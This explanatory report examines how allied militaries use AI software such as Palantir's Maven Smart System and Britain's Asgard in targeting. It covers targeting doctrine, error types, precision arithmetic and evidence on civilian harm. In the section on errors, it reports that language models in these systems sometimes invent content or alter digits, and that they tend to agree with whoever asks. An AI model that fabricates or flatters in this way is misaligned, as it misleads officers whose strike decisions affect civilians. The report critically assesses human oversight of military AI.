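# AI-Enabled Targeting in Allied Militaries: Human Oversight and the Limits of Public Commitments

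## What is AI-enabled targeting, and where do people decide?

AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine-learning software to find, identify, rank or propose the people, objects and places that a military may strike. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, defines targeting as choosing and ranking targets and matching a suitable response to each, which can be a missile, a cyber operation or a talk with a local leader. A target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) gives examples from a companion manual: a fuel site, the chief accountant of a terrorist group, a website, a mobile radar and a motorised infantry brigade. A front company that ships weapons to a terrorist network is also a target, but the network as a whole is not, because it is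 the adversary.

The United States, Britain and other NATO members, Australia and Israel are among the countries whose militaries use such software or are preparing to. Ukraine, a partner outside NATO, has built its own platform, Avengers, and the war there has changed how these other militaries think about finding targets.

These forces are hard to treat separately because they share software, fight together and exchange data. US forces and NATO both run the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff work through targets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command already uses it. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel opened a joint strike campaign against Iran. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper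 for the London defence institute RUSI, describes a British programme, the Digital Targeting Web, that would give commanders data from both national and allied satellites, drones and soldiers. The paper also warns that where allied systems do not connect, one force may mark a building as too risky to strike because of nearby civilians while another's software lists it as a legitimate target.

### The six steps

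Suppose an enemy army keeps attack drones in a warehouse on the edge of a town. US forces would deal with it in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain or, more neutrally, the targeting cycle. (In US manuals, "joint targeting cycle" means a broader planning process with six phases, and these steps are part of its fifth phase.) Allies use nearly the same steps, though Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) adds another, "exploit", after the strike.

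Finding means noticing that something may be there. An analyst used to do this by watching drone video or searching satellite images, and would report that lorries kept arriving at the warehouse after dark. Software can now scan images and intercepted radio signals and flag the building on a map. At this stage the building is only an "emerging target", and staff can still discard it, pass it to planners or put it on a list of places that forces must not strike.

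Fixing establishes what the thing is and exactly where it is. It includes positive identification, in which somebody points another sensor at the warehouse and confirms that it holds drones. Classification software can suggest an identification for the analyst to accept, and British planners want software to choose the extra sensor as well. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that AI is helping to speed up American targeting at these two steps. The need to check still limits that speed. An enemy can send out false radio signals, and Tollast and colleagues expect staff to want a look from the air or from space before they strike anywhere with civilians around.

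Tracking keeps the target under observation. For a warehouse, this mostly means watching who goes in and out. If operators lose a moving target, they have to fix it again and sometimes find it again. Software can follow an object from one sensor to the next and keep its record current. Israel, for instance, uses AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of targets recorded before a conflict.

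Most of the judgment happens in the step called "target". Staff check that a strike on the warehouse would fit the commander's guidance and the law, look for restrictions, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Then someone with the authority decides whether to strike. Weapons specialists have long used computer models to predict what a given bomb does to a given building. Newer software can propose which aircraft or battery across a whole force should attack which target.

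To attack a target, a commander's staff sends the order to a crew, which keeps checking the target's identity until it fires in case, for example, a bus has stopped outside. Software can pass the coordinates directly to the launcher. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the weapon hit and what it did, and can use image-comparison software to help. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this first assessment normally justifies another attack only after a confirmed miss.

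The steps can overlap, and did before AI. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out all six steps, with a much shorter approval process.

### Targets on a list and targets that turn up

The time available for review depends on when the warehouse is identified as a target. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners identify in advance, often by days or weeks. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or change in importance, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. The warehouse is fixed, for example, but it becomes a dynamic target if the drones arrive there this afternoon.

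The deliberate route shows the separate judgments most clearly because different offices make them. The 2018 joint manual describes this route in detail, but parts of the manual are out of date. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the Air Force revised its own targeting publication in May 2026 to incorporate updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions.

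If planners start work on the warehouse three weeks before the strike, an analyst nominates it for development and opens an electronic folder to record what the staff learns about it, such as its function, its coordinates and which part of the roof to hit. Target nomination in this general sense is a formal proposal made before anyone has approved a strike. (American staffs also use "nomination" for a later step, when a commander asks for a target already on the validated lists to go into the next period's plan.) Once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

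The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet the candidate, which means checking that the folder describes it correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend this optional step for targets with a high risk of mistaken characterisation or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. A warehouse that holds both grain and drones would be one example. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies' answer is unfavourable.

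A board or similar body then validates every target on the lists. It checks whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with both the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use its weapons) and the law of war (the rules for conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law). Distinction, the most basic of those rules, allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but forbids them on civilian objects and on civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and decide attacks to take feasible steps to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. A target's status can change, since a warehouse that is a military objective while it holds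 drones may stop being one after they are moved.

If the warehouse passes, it goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if some condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools, and the embassies of countries outside the war belong on a separate no-strike list.

Trained and certified staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. They might conclude that a large bomb at noon would endanger the bakery next to the target but a small one at night would not. The U.S. Air Force's June instruction, *AFI14-417* (2026), includes this estimate in target development, so a figure may exist well before any commander reviews the case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". When staff expect the damage to exceed a regional command's threshold, the decision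 goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on all this and reviews both the choice of target and the forces assigned to it, but the commander makes the decision. In deliberate targeting, the commander normally approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets for a set period, after a briefing on the reasoning behind it. The warehouse is one line on that list. On the day of the strike, the people carrying it out go through the find-to-engage steps to confirm the earlier decisions or cancel the strike.

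If the drones turn up this afternoon, staff have to answer the same questions within hours or minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence but accept that staff may know less about the target before the strike. Counter-terrorism campaigns might involve a planned operation every few weeks and several dynamic targets a day, whereas a large war could bring hundreds of targets daily. At that rate, Tollast and colleagues argue, ministers and senior commanders will have to leave most strike decisions to mid-level or even junior officers. The person who approves the strike on the warehouse may therefore have less time and less staff support than the deliberate process allows.

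### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends targets or weapons for a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told *Task & Purpose* reporter Schogol that he believes America's adversaries are developing autonomous weapons. He gave the simple example of a weapon that fires automatically when an AI-enabled sensor detects movement.

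The same image-recognition model could be used in a decision-support system, where it draws a box around a warehouse on an officer's screen, or in an autonomous weapon, where its output steers the munition. Only the decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, and engineers can remove that step without building a new weapon. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. They count this as a kill chain with no human involvement, although a crew may still operate the gun.

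The distinction matters for regulation because a decision-support system can fall outside the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09). Members of the House of Representatives have proposed making the department write guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

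### Which loop?

Officials usually describe the human role as being in, on or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, no strike happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop the strike. If the officer responsible is distracted, the strike doesn't happen in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

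The terms do not specify how much the loop includes. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price use "the loop" interchangeably with an entire algorithmic decision-making process. Official statements tend to be narrower. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That presumably covers the order to strike the warehouse, but it is unclear whether it covers the earlier identification of the warehouse as a drone store.

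By the time a strike order is ready for approval, a person or a software setting has already determined which buildings deserve a second look and how confident the model must be before it flags one. The target folder includes some images and omits others, and the damage estimate assumes how many people sleep next door. An officer can approve the strike, and so be "in the loop" in the narrow sense, without having made any of these judgments.

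British plans show how far the two meanings can differ. In slides for a March 2026 industry event, cited by Tollast and colleagues, the country's Defence Targeting Enterprise listed "automation by default, human by exception" as one of its principles. A force could follow that principle at every step before the last and still truthfully report that a person approves each strike.

Even soldiers disagree about how much that last approval matters. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Fecteau, a US lieutenant colonel writing in a personal capacity, worries that operators increasingly validate the model's logic when they should challenge it. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, asks what standard applies to a commander when the loop takes under 90 seconds and AI has written the recommendation. The contributor finds no such standard yet in published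 Australian doctrine.

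## How does software turn sensor data into a proposed target?

In a force that uses AI, software and its operators turn raw sensor data into a labelled point on a map well before an officer considers a strike. The Maven Smart System is the best-documented system that does this, but the public record is still thin. Kraus notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) that Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, has a classified budget and has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Most of what outsiders know comes from Palantir, Pentagon demonstrations, and the reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), for which she conducted hundreds of interviews.

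Palantir builds the platform, but Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other companies make the models that identify objects. A mistake on the screen may therefore come from a model that Palantir didn't make.

### What each layer produces

Maven Smart System starts with data feeds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Manson's reporting that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 feeds in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. GovCon Wire also lists intelligence databases and social media.

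Many of these sensors use their own data formats, so this layer mostly converts their data into records that one piece of software can read and place on one map. Users see little of this process. Analysts used to do it by hand, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until late 2021, says analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

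Computer-vision models then search the images. Developers train each model on images that people have labelled, perhaps 10,000 for a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Given a new image, the model typically outputs an object's position, a class such as "vehicle", and a confidence score. Someone has to set the minimum score for a detection to appear. The user sees a yellow box around the object in a satellite image or live drone feed, and can confirm or reject the label.

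The label can only be one of the classes that the developers chose. The model might label a box at the warehouse "building" or "lorry", but it won't label one "drone store" unless somebody trained it on drone stores. Manson says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that, in one early case, Microsoft found the finer classes too hard and cut them to two, people and vehicles. The Maven team had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, but the model labelled all three "person".

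The next layer, fusion, combines the detections with the other feeds. Manson compares the result to Google Earth, with white dots on a map. Each dot comes with its elevation and coordinates, a description of what is there, and whether it is friend or foe. To produce a dot, software or an analyst has to determine that several records describe the same object. For the warehouse, that could mean linking a yellow box on Tuesday's satellite image with a drone video of lorries and a phone intercept from the same street.

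Some software can also raise an alert when the combined data meet a rule. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this feature in MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, but relies on the company's own claims. The Maven map also shows friendly forces. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, reports that the platform can restrict what each person sees by role and clearance, which lets American commanders share one picture with allies.

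From the map, a user can open the workflow that pairs a target with a weapon. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user selects a detected target and sees which aircraft or launchers could strike it, with the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options. Once the user picks one, the platform produces instructions for the strike unit, including the direction of attack and the munition, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Probasco says the request goes up the chain of command in the same software, which can also store the damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to do all this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

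In the doctrine's terms, a yellow box is only a lead until a person nominates the object as a target. But in the demonstrations, the user goes almost directly from selecting the box to comparing weapons. If real operations work the same way, nominating a target may involve little more than a click.

Palantir later added large language models, which are general-purpose models that are trained mostly on text and code and produce text. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role since Palantir brought it onto classified networks under a November 2024 partnership, although the Pentagon has sought other suppliers since a contract dispute in 2026. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst types questions about the battlefield to an assistant and gets back information and proposed courses of action. An officer with a similar tool could ask which buildings in the district have had lorries outside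 after dark this month and get a written answer.

CSIS lists several such tools, including one that works on documents the user uploads and a library of disclosure rules that helps staff decide what they may release to allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. A different part of the system finds objects in pictures. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says language models speed up the steps around a quick decision.

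### How Maven spread

Project Maven began because American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more video than analysts could watch. A colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, and the demonstration impressed Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense. In April 2017, Work signed the founding memo for a team that started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

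The team had algorithms in the field by the end of that year. Special operators in Somalia thought the software was useless and disconnected it, though it later gave them some help in spotting people and vehicles. By the end of 2018 the project had reached more than 60 sites. Google, an early supplier, declined to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir's prototype gradually became the standard place to view the detections.

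The 18th Airborne Corps then adapted an intelligence tool for targeting. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces part of a Bloomberg feature, describes a test at a base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, and the rocket destroyed the tank. According to OODA Loop, this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

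The platform's first heavy operational use was in the war in Ukraine. At first the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with tanks, so the American targeting cell collected new images and had its suppliers retrain the models overnight. The cell gave Ukraine "points of interest", which fell just short of the legal definition of a target, because the United States didn't want to become a party to the war. In one case from Manson's book, the Americans told the Ukrainians about what they had identified as a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

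By early 2024 Maven's algorithms had also located rocket launchers in Yemen. Every US combatant command now has the platform, and Manson reports that American forces have used it against Iran. She explains in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Central Command confirms only that it uses a variety of AI tools and hasn't named the system.

The platform's number of users is uncertain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, based on a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Manson reported more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March 2026. Her figure is safer because the CSIS estimate depends on a company's account of its own growth. Also in March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that the platform would become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. Manson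 expected this to happen by the end of September.

NATO has its own version, MSS NATO. The alliance's communications agency, the NCIA, finalised the purchase from Palantir on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the system is meant to improve "intelligence fusion and targeting", awareness and planning, and to speed up decisions. The purchase took six months once the requirement was outlined, and the allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* quotes the alliance describing Maven as already "active and proven" in nine member countries.

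In August 2025, after NATO had acquired the Maven Smart System, selected staff at its exercise centre in Norway were still learning to use it, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Vice Admiral Morley later told Janes that two of the alliance's headquarters had it installed but that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He also asked for care in how staff enter and extract data.

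### Errors that show on the screen and errors that don't

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop criticising military "AI" as a single category, because a fault in one kind of system may not exist in another. Maven, for example, combines several kinds. A vision model can label a tractor as a tank, but it can't make up a sentence. Of the errors these systems make, only a wrong label on a clear image is obvious to someone looking at the screen.

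A vision model can wrongly detect an object or miss one. If the yellow box surrounds a tractor and the label reads "tank", an analyst can reject it. This gets harder as the object gets smaller. Manson mentions objects as small as three pixels, and at that size the analyst has little more to go on than the model does. A missed object is harder to catch, because no box draws attention to it. The analyst would have to go through the unmarked images, which is the work the Pentagon bought the software to reduce. People miss things too. During one live American raid, an algorithm flagged someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

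Users can sometimes notice that a model is getting worse even if they can't catch each mistake. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. But an enemy can change how its vehicles look faster than the weather changes. Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explains that a striped lorry no longer looks like the images the model learned from. He expects any one paint job to work only briefly, until developers retrain the model on thousands of striped vehicles.

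Decoys produce detections where there is nothing worth hitting. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry says its system can tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat. At least some of the country's drone makers are more cautious. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds drones, says a strike always requires the operator's command, so that civilians don't come under fire. Livingstone (2026) interviewed him and other developers for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Military Times article that Air Force Times also carried.

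Stale data is a different problem, because the record was once correct. If the enemy moved the drones out of the warehouse last week, the dot on the map may look the same. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab that had once stood inside the perimeter of a neighbouring naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the two by 2016. It isn't clear whether AI helped choose the target, and one analyst quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said that failing to update the intelligence would be a human error in any case.

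An operator might catch an outdated record if the display showed its date. Otherwise, the operator would have to request a new image, and the change would have to be visible from above. An overhead image could show a new wall, but a warehouse looks much the same from above whether it is full or empty.

Fusion can wrongly link records that concern different places. Suppose the intercepted phone belongs to the baker next door, but its estimated position is rough enough to cover both buildings, and the software links it to the warehouse. The image and the intercept are both accurate, but the dot is wrong. It may look more trustworthy than either record alone because two sources appear to support it. The user can catch the error only by opening both records and checking whether they concern the same place.

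A link can also be missing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military overlooked a note identifying one of its targets as a school. The map won't show a note like that if nobody has connected the database containing it to the target's record.

The language model adds the risk of a fluent but false summary. Bentley, an expert interviewed by The National, said such models occasionally flip a digit, swap a few words or "just make something up". In a latitude written in decimal degrees, an error in the third decimal place moves the point by between about 110 metres and a kilometre, which is enough to shift the coordinates from the warehouse to somebody's house. The sentence still reads well with the wrong digit, so the reader has to check the source document to find the mistake.

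Manson also points out that these models tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks whether the warehouse holds drones may get a yes partly because of the question's wording. Developers can have a model check its answer before displaying it, but it isn't publicly known how far the Pentagon has done so.

### The 60 per cent figure

The most quoted figure for Maven's accuracy is 60 per cent. In March 2026 Livingstone still wrote that Maven correctly identifies roughly 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. She credits Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, adds that the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps and that the system's training data was skewed towards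 desert scenes.

The report is probably Manson's February 2024 magazine feature, for which she visited the corps in about 2023. If so, the tests are more than two and a half years old, and the models have changed since. No later test score seems to be public. CSIS writes that performance has by all accounts "improved dramatically" since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but it gives no accuracy figure. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven has performed in the war with Iran. Anyone who quotes 60 per cent as today's accuracy, or claims that today's accuracy is much better, is therefore guessing.

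The older figures show how much accuracy depends on the setting. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle. An experimental US Air Force system, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. An officer who sees "90 per cent" next to a yellow box shouldn't read it as a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right unless someone has checked the scores against results in that kind of terrain.

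It's also unclear whether the published percentages measure the same thing. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report of about 80 per cent accuracy in December 2017, a week into the first combat trials. Manson's book, as Kraus summarises it, says that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because the share of real objects that a model finds can differ from the share of its detections that are correct. The second measure, called precision, matters more to somebody deciding whether to believe a detection.

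### What happens when targets are rare

A classifier can seem good and still have low precision. Suppose that 20,000 of the 1,000,000 adults in a territory, or 2 per cent, are fighters. A hypothetical program rates every adult, a task similar to the one Israel's Lavender software reportedly performed in Gaza. The hypothetical program finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

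The program flags 18,000 fighters (90 per cent of 20,000) and 9,800 civilians (1 per cent of 980,000). The precision of the resulting list is 18,000 divided by 27,800, or about 65 per cent, so more than a third of the people on it are civilians. The territory has 49 civilians for every fighter, so even a small error rate among civilians adds many names to the list.

"Accuracy" in the everyday sense, the share of all adults put in the right group, is misleading here. The program scores 98.8 per cent, but a program that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent.

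In general, if *b* is the fighters' share of the population, *r* the share of fighters that the program finds and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Only one factor changes at a time in the table. The figures for the other two thresholds are also invented, but they follow the typical pattern in which software with a lower threshold finds more fighters and flags more civilians.

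| Case | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Rarer target: 0.2% are fighters | 1,800 | 200 | 9,980 | 15% |
| Lower threshold: finds 95%, wrongly flags 3% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 29,400 | 39% |
| Higher threshold: finds 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 14,000 | 6,000 | 1,960 | 88% |

When the target is rarer, about 85 per cent of the people the software flags are civilians, even though the software is as good as before. A test score from one war can therefore be a poor guide to the lists the same program would produce in another. With the lower threshold, the force finds 1,000 more fighters but puts 19,600 more civilians on the list, and whoever sets the threshold is making that trade, knowingly or not.

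The same arithmetic applies to vehicles and buildings, since most lorries carry no drones and most warehouses hold nothing of military interest. In practice, nobody knows the true number of fighters during a war, so a force can only estimate precision by checking a sample of flags against other evidence. The error rates also change with terrain, weather and whatever the enemy does to hide.

A flag does not automatically lead to a strike, and human review can improve the list considerably. If reviewers rejected 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged civilians in the original example and kept every fighter, 1,960 civilians would remain on the list and precision would rise to about 90 per cent. To do that, reviewers would need evidence that the program hadn't already used, because a reviewer who looks at the same phone records and images will often find the same reasons for suspicion.

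## Why do allied governments want AI in targeting, and do the claims hold?

Governments buy targeting software despite its errors because they expect it to speed up their forces, let fewer staff handle more targets, spare civilians, help them keep up with adversaries who accept fewer limits, and make it easier to fight alongside allies. Some evidence supports the claim about staff, though it is old, and there is almost no public evidence for the claim about civilians.

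### Speed, and Britain's Asgard programme

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X in March 2026 that AI tools can turn work that used to take hours or even days "into seconds", and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with that post.

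Speed matters most against targets that move. A rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a force that needs an hour to identify it and choose a weapon may strike after it has left. The UK government explains its Digital Targeting Web with a similar example, in which a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation disables it.

Asgard is the British Army's early version of that web. The Ministry of Defence announced it in October 2024, and British soldiers have since tried it on NATO's eastern flank. In the press release *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the UK government promised more accurate targeting, faster strike decisions and a longer reach. It also tied Asgard to the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, its plan for the armed forces, under which the Army is to achieve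 a "tenfold increase in lethality" over ten years.

It's unclear what would count as meeting that goal, since lethality could mean enemy losses per day, the number of targets a brigade can strike at once, or something else. The UK Defence Journal's *Army promises tenfold increase in lethality* acknowledges that such phrases may sound vague, but lists the firepower, surveillance, autonomy and AI that the ministry plans to combine. HRFCA's summary of the review, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), adds armoured vehicles, long-range weapons and swarms of land drones. Because the plan combines so many capabilities, even a measured tenfold rise wouldn't show how much of it came from AI.

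The budget is also unclear. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that the ministry has said more than £1 billion backs Asgard. HRFCA's summary gives "up to £1bn" for the whole Digital Targeting Web, which is due in 2027. Both figures may refer to the same money. The House of Lords Library reports that MPs, peers and defence experts have questioned whether the government has funded its wider defence plans enough to deliver them on time.

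In mid-January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that had won four-year contracts for Asgard. They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, older defence suppliers such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and general technology and consulting companies such as Oracle, BT and Deloitte. Computer Weekly calls their products "autonomous targeting systems", but the ministry describes them as decision support. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of what the ministry calls Sense-Decide-Effect, so the ministry is paying for speed in the part of the cycle where staff exercise most of their judgment.

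Drone Wars UK has researched and campaigned on military drones since 2010. Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions erode oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". The group also calls the ministry's assurances about human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, sees a risk that AI pushes people further out of the decision and makes it easier to resort to violence. Computer Weekly asked the ministry what it was doing to prevent these outcomes and got no reply.

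"Inevitably" goes too far. If software finds a launcher in one minute instead of three hours, a commander could use some of the saved time to check the target. But that may not happen. Suppose that finding and identifying a target takes 180 minutes and human review takes 20, a tenth of the total. If software cuts the first step to one minute and the review stays the same, the review takes up 20 of the remaining 21 minutes. Any commander who wants to go faster still will look at the review next, since there is almost nothing else left to cut.

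Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia raise a similar worry in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. They argue that when people and machines work at such different speeds, technology may drive human decisions even with strict safeguards.

The British review's idea of speed also covered more than quick strikes. A member of the review team writes in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that the review's underlying idea was "tempo dominance", meaning that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins. The writer also complains that British defence projects worth more than £20 million take an average of 6.5 years to procure. This is a good argument for buying software sooner and for retraining models overnight, as the American targeting cell did to handle snow in Ukraine, but not for spending less time deciding whether to strike a particular building.

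### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Armies also want the software because they expect to have more targets than their staff can handle. In 2020 General Michael Kurilla, then commander of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, he later brought parts of Maven and the same approach to Central Command. The same reasoning applies to Britain, where the government hopes to raise the number of full-time soldiers to just 76,000 but expects ten times the lethality.

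Most of the evidence comes from Probasco's August 2024 study for CSET, which is now a historical document. It is a case study of Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises through which the corps developed Maven. Probasco presents the exercises as a success at a time when most discussion of Pentagon software buying was about missed opportunities. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how soldiers and engineers can build a system together than for judging whether the resulting targets were right.

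The main comparison is that a team of 20 people using Maven did work that had required 2,000 in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq. But the 20 were working in an exercise, which reproduces only some of the difficulty of fighting an enemy who hides, lies and shoots back. The figure may also exclude people who did part of the work elsewhere, such as the engineers who maintained the models. And the comparison covers only the amount of work done, not how many mistakes either team made.

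Still, a gain far smaller than claimed could matter a great deal. If the comparison overstates the gain tenfold, a corps would need only 200 people where it once needed 2,000. Probasco also reasonably describes the old method as manual and prone to inefficiency and error, since people who copy coordinates between eight or nine systems will sometimes copy them wrongly.

The figure of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour often appears next to the staffing comparison, but the study, as quoted by Army Times, calls it the "ultimate goal" for the system and the soldiers together. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. A single commander who made them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Many decisions would presumably be quick dismissals of obvious non-targets, which would leave more time for the rest. But a force that aims for this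 rate plans to use the time it saves on more targets rather than on checking each one more carefully.

More recent evidence is about administrative work. Leaders of an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division told DefenseScoop that tools they built in Maven had reduced "the amount of monotonous staff work" by pulling together records of personnel, equipment and property. That saving is believable, and a mistake in a property record is less dangerous than a mistake in targeting.

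### Does it protect civilians?

Advocates also argue that better information leads to fewer wrong strikes. British officials promise that Asgard will make targeting more accurate, and a Palantir spokesperson told reporters that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". This is plausible because software doesn't get tired after six hours of drone video, can detect a person whom human screeners miss, and can check every proposed target against a no-strike list. RUSI lists collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments among the tasks for which the US military can use AI tools, so the same platform that proposes a strike could also help staff find reasons to cancel it.

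*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, is the only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven reached a location. The Intercept published it simultaneously under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson's book, Maven's models reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that US special forces used, in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three columns below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

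| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose sharply, which alone would probably have increased deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly two-thirds of the additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes and one-third to a higher toll per strike.

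The rise in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance alone, because the numbers are small. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to a little over one in five of 153, or more than 30.

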